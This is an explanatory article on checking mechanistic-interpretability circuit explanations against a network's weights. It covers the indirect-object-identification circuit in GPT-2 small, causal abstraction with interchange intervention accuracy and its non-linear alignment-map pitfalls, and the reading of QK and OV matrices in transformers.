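# Checking a circuit explanation against a neural network's weights

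## What a circuit explanation claims

A circuit explanation describes how a trained neural network produces one behaviour. It identifies a small part of the network, states what each component in that part does, and explains how the components together produce the network's answer. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to a programmer trying to turn a complicated binary back into readable source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

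The comparison with source code is imperfect because a neural network never had a source file to check a reconstruction against. Training produced the network, and a researcher proposes the explanation afterwards, usually after watching the network run on a limited set of examples. The explanation can read well, fit all of those examples and still misdescribe what the network does, so researchers need to check it against the network's weights.

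### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A network's *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. They define what the network computes on every possible input. *Activations* are the intermediate values the network produces when it runs on a particular input, so a record of them covers only the inputs that someone has run. A fact about the weights holds for all inputs, although it can take a lot of work to find out what it implies for behaviour.

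Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the architecture behind today's AI assistants. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and predicts the next token. Each token position carries a running vector called the *residual stream*. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and then adds a result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum,

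$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedded input and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers so far. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token. These scores are *logits*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how far any single component pushed one word up or another word down.

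*Attention heads* move information between positions. Each head performs two separable operations, each with its own product of weight matrices. The *QK matrix* determines where the head attends by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from that position and each earlier one. The *OV matrix* determines what the head reads from the attended positions and writes into the stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer run independently and add their outputs together, so researchers can study them one at a time.

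*MLP layers* (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately. They expand the vector, apply a nonlinear function and project the result back down. Researchers have found MLP layers harder to interpret than heads, and Elhage and colleagues built their framework on small models without them.

A *circuit* is a subset of these components and connections which somebody holds responsible for one behaviour.

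### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on sentences that stop just before a name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which has already appeared twice. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out that it suits this kind of study because the correct answer is a single token and the prompt templates vary in controlled ways. Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of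 the time.

A short algorithm solves the task: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this algorithm.

"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output, finding first the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence those heads, and so on towards the input. It used path patching, which runs the model on an IOI sentence but replaces what one head sends along a chosen route with what the same head computes on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls sharply, that route mattered.

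At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend back to the first "John" and record its position. *Previous-token heads* have also copied information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and *induction heads* attend to "went" to get the same position information. At the final word, "to", the *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass this signal into the queries of the *name-mover heads*. A name mover copies whatever name it attends to. The signal reduces its attention to both occurrences of "John", so it attends to "Mary" and raises the logit of "Mary".

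| Class | Heads (layer.head, from zero) | Where they act | Main target of attention | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | copy information about the name one place forward |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signal the repeat and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | give the same signal by another route |
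| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | take over if the name movers are missing |

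Nobody writing the algorithm in advance would have included the heads in the last two rows. The negative name movers lower the right answer's logit, and Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model avoid high loss when it is wrong. They found the backup heads by knocking out all three name movers at once. The gap between the two names' logits shrank by just 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. Four of the eight backups already behaved much like name movers before the knockout. The rest vary, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

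Researchers still use this circuit as a reference. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) used the published heads and their roles as a test case because other researchers had assigned those roles before the new work began.

### Location, role and composition

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network. For checking, it is better to split the "what" in two, because an explanation can be right about what each part does but wrong about how the parts connect, or the reverse. This gives three claims to check. The *location* claim is about which parts matter, in this case heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 at the final word. The *role* claim is about what they compute, which is a signal that marks the repeated name. The *composition* claim is about how that signal produces the answer. It changes the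 name movers' queries, and the name movers change the logits.

Head 10.7 shows a sound location with a role that needed rewriting. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover, and on IOI prompts the label fits. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined the same head across ordinary web text and found a more general job. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that already occurs in the text, head 10.7 attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", it pushes down a second "love", which leaves more room for "war". Names have no special standing here. The new description also makes sense of something Wang and colleagues had seen and could not explain, which is that the negative heads pushed less hard against "Mary" once the name movers were gone. With less of a prediction to suppress, there is less suppression. (In head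 10.7 the effect even turned slightly positive, and copy suppression alone does not account for that.)

The role assigned to a component can be more wrong than this. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that handle clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The leading head mattered to the behaviour but carried broad context from the prompt, so "addition head" would be the wrong label, even though several results suggested it. Removing a small set of the heads damaged the behaviour, their activations contained readable information about the task, and restoring the leading head's activation repaired most of the damage. Quirke then moved the activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This made the addition answer more likely, but a control activation that involved no change of operation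 increased that answer's probability even more.

An explanation can be right about the parts and their rough jobs but wrong about their composition. "The S-inhibition heads suppress the subject" could describe two different wirings. The heads might lower the logit of "John" directly, or they might redirect the name movers, which then affect the logits. Wang and colleagues traced the effect through the name movers' queries, which is the second wiring. A fluent account of the circuit by GPT-5, reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), gives the first. That guess is wrong for this network but reasonable, because the mechanism exists in others. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for the strongest suppressing head in three other language models, and in each of them that head attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit directly.

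Claims about location are harder to settle than they look. It is fair to say that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the name in the intact model, but the model does not need them to do so, because backup heads can take over. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers out of the circuit, after finding that the model coped well with the loss of any single MLP layer except the first. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, however, the model could no longer do the task. Their claims about the heads may all be correct, but the list of 26 parts still leaves out something the behaviour depends on.

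### Matching answers and matching mechanisms

The weakest evidence for such a story is that it predicts the network's outputs. These include the network's mistakes, which an account of the model, rather than of the task, should also predict. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether the IOI circuit picks the same wrong name as GPT-2 small on the prompts where the model errs. The evidence is stronger when the story predicts outputs nobody had looked at. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model relies on detecting a repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. When they added a sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small rated "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from under 1%. Adding a sentence about John did not have this effect. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

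A network *structurally implements* an algorithm if the algorithm's intermediate steps correspond to parts of the network that play the same causal roles. Predicting the network's outputs, however accurately, does not show this, because many algorithms give the same outputs. For example, the rules "avoid the name that was repeated" and "avoid the position where the repeated name first appeared" choose the same name on every ordinary IOI sentence. Testing on such sentences therefore cannot distinguish them, even though the first rule requires the network to pass along a name and the second a position.

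Networks with different architectures can also do the same task in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a Mamba model, which is not a transformer, that does the IOI task. It uses convolutions to shift names one position forward and does the key operations in a hidden state in its 39th layer. The three-step algorithm, taken literally, fails on the prompts with both names repeated because it discards both and has nothing left to output, whereas GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary" about three times in four. The algorithm therefore describes the task, while what the network does only matches it on the usual sentences.

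Interventions give stronger evidence, since they can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs. Wang and colleagues used them to test the two rules above. They ran the model on the usual sentence but patched in the S-inhibition heads' output from altered versions of it. One version swapped the two names in the opening clause, which changed where "John" first appeared but kept it as the repeated name. Patching in the output from this version made the model switch to "John". When they kept the positions and inverted only the information about which name was repeated, the model still preferred "Mary", but less strongly. So these heads pass on information about both the position and the identity of the repeated name, and position has the larger effect.

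An intervention supports claims only about that intervention and the prompts tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this applies to circuit discovery in general. They point out that if removing a circuit changes the behaviour, this shows the effect of that removal, but removing other circuits might have the same effect.

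Under the most demanding standard, the explanation must account for the weights. If a name mover copies names, its OV matrix should turn the vector for any name into a higher logit for that name, including names that never occurred in a test sentence. A researcher can compute this from the matrices, with some idealisation. Wang and colleagues did so for the name movers, assuming that the head attends perfectly to the name, and McDougall and colleagues did it for head 10.7 across the model's whole vocabulary.

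The rest of the IOI explanation has less support from the weights. Wang and colleagues write that they ran out of time to test whether the QK matrices of the duplicate-token heads detect repeats, whether the OV matrices of those heads copy positions, and whether the induction heads' weights have the structure their name implies. For those heads, the evidence comes from attention patterns and interventions. They also say they do not understand the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads.

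## When a network implements a described algorithm

Wang and colleagues described their circuit with words like "signal" and "suppress", which leave room to argue over whether a network really works that way. Causal abstraction defines a simpler description as fitting a detailed system when changing a variable in the description has the same effect as changing the matching part of the system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare a neural network to the weather or an economy, where researchers group many small quantities into a few large ones they can reason about. A network is easier to study than either because researchers can measure and set every small quantity exactly. The paper also restates patching, ablation and causal scrubbing (which swaps activations wherever the explanation implies that the swap should not matter) in terms of causal abstraction.

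### From a description to a score

To test the description "add a and b, then add c", a researcher first writes it as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. This model has three inputs, an intermediate variable $s = a + b$, and an output $y = s + c$. A network that implements it must output the sum of the three inputs and also have a stage where it has added a and b but not yet c, so that someone could change $s$ without changing c's contribution.

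The alignment map specifies which part of the network stands for which variable. In the simplest case, it assigns $s$ to one hidden unit or a group of them.

The test itself is patching. The researcher picks a base input and a source input, runs the algorithm on the base, and sets $s$ to the value it would have on the source. This gives a predicted output. Then the researcher runs the network on the base and inserts, in the part that stands for $s$, the activation from the source. The network passes on that pair if its output matches the prediction. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs on which it passes:

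$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[N\big(x_i;\,h_s\leftarrow h_s(x'_i)\big)=A\big(x_i;\,s\leftarrow s(x'_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_i$ is a base input, $x'_i$ is its source, $N$ and $A$ are the outputs of the network and the algorithm, $h_s$ is the activation that stands for $s$, and the arrow means "set to". For a language model, $N$ is the answer with the highest probability.

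The full relation asks for more than a high score. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),$$

for every intervention $i$ in a stated set. $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\omega$ converts an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ converts the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating and then intervening. The equation covers intermediate values as well as outputs, whereas IIA checks outputs on a sample of pairs.

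### Two networks that add three numbers

Networks A and B each have one hidden layer of two units and no nonlinearity. A's hidden units hold $(a+b,\ c)$ and B's hold $(a,\ b+c)$. Both networks output the sum of their hidden units. Their weight matrices are

$$W_1^{A}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2^{A}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad
W_1^{B}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2^{B}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

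Multiplying the two layers together gives the same result for both:

$$W_2^{A}W_1^{A}=W_2^{B}W_1^{B}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

So A and B agree on every possible input, and no amount of input-output testing can tell them apart.

Patching can distinguish A from B. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source. If we patch $s$ = 9 from the source into the base, where $c$ = 3, the algorithm predicts an output of 12. A's hidden values are (3, 3) on the base and (9, 7) on the source. B's are (1, 5) on the base and (4, 12) on the source.

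| Network | What the patch replaces | Hidden values afterwards | Output (prediction: 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first unit | (9, 3) | 12 |
| B | first unit | (4, 5) | 9 |
| B | second unit | (1, 12) | 13 |
| B | both units | (4, 12) | 16 |

A passes on this and every other pair because patching its first unit always gives $a' + b' + c$, where primes mark source values. B fails no matter which units the patch replaces.

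B's score still depends on which pairs the researcher chooses. Suppose all the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9. Patching B's first unit then gives the predicted answer whenever base and source have the same b, so B's IIA is 10%. If base and source had the same b in every test pair, B would score 100%.

A more flexible alignment map cannot recover $a+b$ from B's hidden layer either. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both produce the hidden values (1, 5), but $a+b$ is 3 for the first and 4 for the second, and no function of (1, 5) can return both numbers. The same two inputs also rule out a perfect patching score. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the algorithm predicts 12 for the base (1, 2, 3) and 11 for the base (1, 3, 2), but B starts from the same hidden state both times and must give the same answer.

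Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful*, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. "Add a and b, then add c" is behaviourally faithful to both A and B but explanatorily faithful only to A.

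### Variables spread across several units

In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own unit. For example, suppose we change A so that its hidden units hold $a+b+c$ and $a+b-c$, and its output copies the first unit. The hidden values are (6, 0) on the base and (16, 2) on the source, and patching either unit, or both, never gives an output of 12. But half the sum of the two units is $a+b$, and half their difference is $c$. If a researcher converts the hidden layer to those coordinates, changes the first from 3 to 9, and converts back, the hidden values become (12, 6) and the network outputs 12. This network therefore does merge $a$ and $b$ before adding $c$, in the sense the patching test can detect, although no single unit holds $a+b$.

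Alignment maps in current work do the same thing. Each map is an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher patches some of these coordinates and converts the result back into activations. In *distributed alignment search*, the usual method, the map is trained until the patched network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that were not used in training. The original version of the method allows only rotations as maps.

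Geiger, Harding and Icard describe networks trained to look at two pairs of objects and say whether the pairs agree, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Psychologists suspected that solving this task takes three comparisons, one inside each pair and one between the results. Researchers could not find groups of units in the networks that represented the two comparisons inside the pairs until they rotated the hidden layer.

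The freedom has a price, which shows up if B gains a third hidden unit. The unit holds $a+b$, and its weight to the output is zero:

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\1&1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The network still adds $a$ to $b+c$, but it now also stores a correct copy of $a+b$ in a spare unit that nothing else uses. The description "add a and b, then add c" would therefore pass a test that only compared activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation's causal structure to fit the network's at each stage. The description fails this requirement because patching the spare unit leaves the output at 6.

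If any invertible linear map is allowed, we can choose as coordinates the spare third unit (which holds $a+b$), the first unit plus the second minus the third (which equals $c$ on every real input), and the first unit. On the base these are 3, 3 and 1. Changing the $a+b$ coordinate to 9, keeping the other two, and converting back gives a hidden layer of (1, 11, 9) and an output of 12. The patch works for every pair, so the false description scores 100%. It works because the conversion also raises the second unit from 5 to 11, and the output depends on that unit. The network is in exactly the state it would reach on the input (1, 8, 3). In effect, the patch recovers the input, changes $b$ so that $a+b$ is 9, and recomputes the hidden layer.

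A rotation cannot do this because it writes along the same directions that it reads, and the only direction that holds $a+b$ by itself has no effect on the output. So whether this network implements the algorithm depends on whether the researcher allows all invertible linear maps or only rotations.

### Any algorithm, given a free enough map

Philosophers raised this worry before anyone applied it to trained networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued against the idea that a system implements a computation whenever somebody can map its states onto the computation's states, because that condition is too easy to meet for implementation to mean anything. David Chalmers answered that the system must also have separate parts with the right causal relations between them. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, and for a while that seemed sufficient.

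Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it is not enough if the alignment map can be any invertible function. For any algorithm, and any network that meets five assumptions, some map makes every patch agree with the algorithm's prediction. (The patches are of the usual kind, with values the network can produce from real inputs, including values from earlier patches.)

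| Assumption | Meaning | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | somebody could in principle list all the inputs, as with text or digital images | networks that accept arbitrary real numbers |
| Injective layers | different inputs leave different activations at every layer | layers that merge inputs, as in A and B |
| Reachable outputs | from every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer | language models that can never rank certain tokens first |
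| Enough room | the network has a unit for each variable, in a workable order, with a unit left over in every layer | very small or shallow networks |
| Correct answers | the network solves the task on every input | untrained or weak models |

Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable for large models. They prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights have injective layers with probability one. They also found no two inputs that produced the same activations in the small networks they trained.

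The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies its input, and with it every value the algorithm would compute. The map can therefore use coordinates that each carry all of this information. A patch combines coordinates from different runs, and most such combinations never occur on any real input. Since nothing determines in advance which activation a new combination should convert back to, the map can send it to one from which the rest of the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. There are always enough such activations. As a result, the map carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to output the result.

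The theorem does not apply to A or B, since both merge different inputs. B's hidden layer has the same activations for (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), so no map could make the false description fit. Most large models probably keep such inputs distinct, so false descriptions of them can't be ruled out this way.

### Aligning algorithms with untrained models

A map may exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps and compared three kinds. The first leaves the units as they are and picks the best group of them, the second is linear (a rotation or reflection), and the third is a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

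The experiment on the two-pairs task used a small three-layer network that was right more than 99% of the time. It tested one algorithm that compares inside both pairs first, and another that compares inside the left pair only and does the rest in one step. With linear maps, IIA for both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the inner comparisons exist early in the network and then disappear. When the map was a reversible network, the drop vanished and IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the finding about where the network holds a variable depended on the map. The largest maps also reached over 80% IIA on a version of the network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

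A third algorithm, which copies the first object and computes the answer from there, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it, since the information seems to be present. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even multi-layered reversible networks failed to learn the maps guaranteed by the theorem, but that seems true only of the third algorithm, since training succeeded for the other two.

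The language-model experiments used the IOI task and Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. The algorithm was much coarser than the circuit Wang and colleagues described. It has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is ABBA, so the answer is A, Juana. Of the sizes tested, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task. The reversible maps nonetheless aligned the algorithm with every size, and they reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. (Scores were lower for the fully trained 31- and 70-million models, perhaps because late training had made their activations harder to use.)

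The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every step, including before training began. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability. Before step 3,000 the model could not do the task, so the eight-layer map's high scores in that period must come mostly from the map itself. The theorem does not explain these scores, because it assumes a network that already solves the task, so they are a separate and more practical warning.

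### Which alignments count

One response is to restrict the maps. Linear maps are the usual choice, partly because the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can directly read a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that, when they wrote, nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But researchers have found one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encode a symbol's identity as the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence as the vector's length. A linear test could reject a true explanation of such a network, but allowing nonlinear maps might make the test accept a false one. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own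 accuracy, so even a linear map can contribute some of the answer.

The debate repeats an older one about *probes*, small models trained to read a variable out of a network's activations. A large enough probe can learn the task itself. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as penalising a probe for its complexity, but never agreed on one.

Another response is to require an alignment to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues tried this on the IOI task by training the map on one set of names and testing it on a completely different set. IIA was low, which is good evidence that the map had memorised facts about particular names. The maps had done well on randomly held-out pairs, so this usual precaution had not exposed the problem. However, this is one experiment on one task, and a map can also fail on new names because its training covered too few of them.

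Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion, but generalisation matters for a deeper reason in their account. If explaining a system means saying what would happen under each change and being able to bring those changes about, then even a contorted map succeeds, because it gives full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in this minimal sense, but they deny that every such implementation explains anything.

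Their example is a circuit for the two-pairs task that compares the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. No part of it compares the second pair, but a researcher can reconstruct that comparison from the other two values, because the second pair matches exactly when the first comparison and the final answer agree. Under this translation, the circuit implements the three-comparison algorithm. However, the interventions are odd, because setting "the first pair matches" to true requires both fixing that value and rewiring the final step so that it uses only the second pair.

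The difference shows up on new material. If a child who solves the task with shapes and faces really makes three comparisons, she should also be able to handle pairs of arrows once she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. The contorted translation gives no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard want explanations whose variables are native to the way a system works. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's answers on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira. By this standard, the reason to believe an alignment is that it predicts behaviour that nobody used to build it. Someone who cares only about a fixed set of inputs has less reason to require such predictions.

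An IIA score below 100% is also hard to interpret. If a network follows the described algorithm except on one pair of objects, then strictly speaking it implements a different algorithm that includes the exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the simpler description might still be the better explanation, because it lets us treat the exception as an error. But IIA alone doesn't show whether the remaining few per cent are errors or signs of another mechanism.

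The remaining response is to state one's assumptions about how networks store information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. Even the sparse autoencoder, for example, is meant to find a network's concepts without human guidance. It splits activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once, so anyone using it assumes that the concepts are linear and rarely active. Restricting the maps is a similar assumption, and it needs support other than the patching scores it makes possible. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption because the scores of linear maps tracked the model's ability as it learned, but they admit that they cannot formalize this intuition.

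Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a trained network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can match more or less closely. The theorem does not rule this out, but it shows that patching with an unrestricted map could not identify that explanation, because rival algorithms would also pass the test.

In the version of B with the spare unit, the output weight on that unit is zero, so the network never uses the unit's copy of $a+b$, whatever score an alignment map achieves. Showing this doesn't require a theory of how networks store information.

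## Reading a mechanism from the weight matrices

The zero on the spare unit's output was easy to interpret because the network was tiny and we knew what each unit represented. In a trained transformer, a typical weight connects one coordinate of the residual stream to one coordinate of a query vector, and nobody knows what either coordinate means. Elhage and colleagues address this by multiplying weight matrices together until the product's rows and columns both correspond to tokens, so that each entry describes the effect of one token on another.

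### The QK and OV matrices

An attention head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream's vector at position $i$. The query at position $i$ is $W_Q x_i$ and the key at position $j$ is $W_K x_j$. The attention score for the pair is their dot product, up to a constant:

$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)=x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j,\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K.$$

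A softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to one. The head then computes a value $W_Vx_j$ at each position, averages the values using these shares, and multiplies the result by $W_O$:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i=W_O\sum_j A_{ij}W_Vx_j=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad W_{OV}=W_OW_V.$$

The four matrices therefore act only through two products. This matters for checking an explanation because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ would not change the head's behavior.

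To put tokens at both ends, take a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers. Write $W_E$ for the embedding matrix, so that $x_j=W_Et_j$ for a token $t_j$, and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix. Substituting these into the equations above gives

$$\mathrm{logits}_i=W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\big)\,t_j,\qquad s^h_{ij}=t_i^\top\big(W_E^\top W^h_{QK}W_E\big)\,t_j.$$

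The first term predicts the next token from the current one alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term belongs to one head. The expanded OV matrix, $W_UW_{OV}W_E$, gives the change in every token's logit when the head attends to a given token. The expanded QK matrix, $W_E^\top W_{QK}W_E$, gives the attention score for every pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has roughly 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand such a model as one might understand a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but the model contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

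### What a copying head looks like

Suppose a model has three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "store", and a residual stream with only two dimensions. Its matrices are

$$W_E=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_U=W_E^\top,$$

where the columns of $W_E$ are the vectors for the three tokens. Multiplying them out gives the expanded OV matrix:

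| Change in the logit of | Attending to "Mary" | Attending to "John" | Attending to "store" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| "John" | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| "store" | −2 | −2 | 4 |

If the head gives 90% of its attention to "Mary", that position adds 0.9 times the first column to the logits, which is 1.8 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and −1.8 for "store". If the head copies tokens, the diagonal entries should be positive and the largest in their columns, as they are here. Reversing the sign of $W_{OV}$ turns the head into a suppressor, and the most negative entry in each column is then on the diagonal. If we instead swap the two columns of $W_{OV}$, the head raises the logit for "John" when it attends to "Mary" and for "Mary" when it attends to "John", and the diagonal entries for both names fall to zero.

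The matrix has billions of entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a mixture of tokens that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of that same mixture. The copying matrix above has eigenvalues 6, 2 and 0, and the name-swapping one has 6, −2 and 0. A random matrix should have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model are copying heads.

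The measure can mislead. The matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix}5&4\\-2&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 3 and 1, but attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 4. Elhage and colleagues know that such cases exist and still treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence, because they agreed with the diagonal entries and with manual inspection. It is also not obvious what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, some heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of the words themselves.

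The expanded matrices can also predict mistakes. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV matrix raises "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". The OV matrix's effect doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the expanded weights, errors that someone studying only the model's correct completions would have had no reason to look for.

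### Composition and induction heads

In a model with two attention layers, a second-layer head reads a stream that already contains the first layer's output. A first-layer head can therefore influence its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, which is Q-composition. The K-composition score for an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ is

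$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if $h_1$ writes only along directions that $h_2$'s keys ignore. The Q-composition score uses the transpose of $W^{h_2}_{QK}$ instead, and the V-composition score uses $W^{h_2}_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues subtract the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shapes, and most pairs of heads fall below it. A high score shows that $h_2$ can read what $h_1$ writes, but it doesn't show what the information is.

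They used these scores to explain induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared before. If a text contains "green lamp" and later "green", an induction head at the second "green" attends to "lamp" and raises its logit. This takes two layers. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about "green" onto the position of "lamp". The induction head builds its key at "lamp" from that information, so the query from the second "green" matches it.

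The story makes two predictions about the weights. The induction head's expanded OV matrix should be a copying matrix. The matrix for the path through the previous-token head,

$$W_E^\top W^{h_2}_{QK}W^{h_1}_{OV}W_E,$$

should give its highest scores when the two tokens are the same. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the eigenvalues of both matrices were strongly skewed towards the positive for every induction head. They considered whether this was circular, since they had picked out these heads for their high K-composition scores in the first place. But a large product of matrices can have eigenvalues of either sign, so the selection does not explain why they came out positive.

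The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of which words follow which is no help. That supports the description of what induction heads do, but says less about how they do it. In models that store position information in the residual stream, a different algorithm can produce the same attention pattern, and the path matrix is what ties these heads to the previous-token mechanism. (Chan and colleagues later tested the induction story more rigorously with causal scrubbing.)

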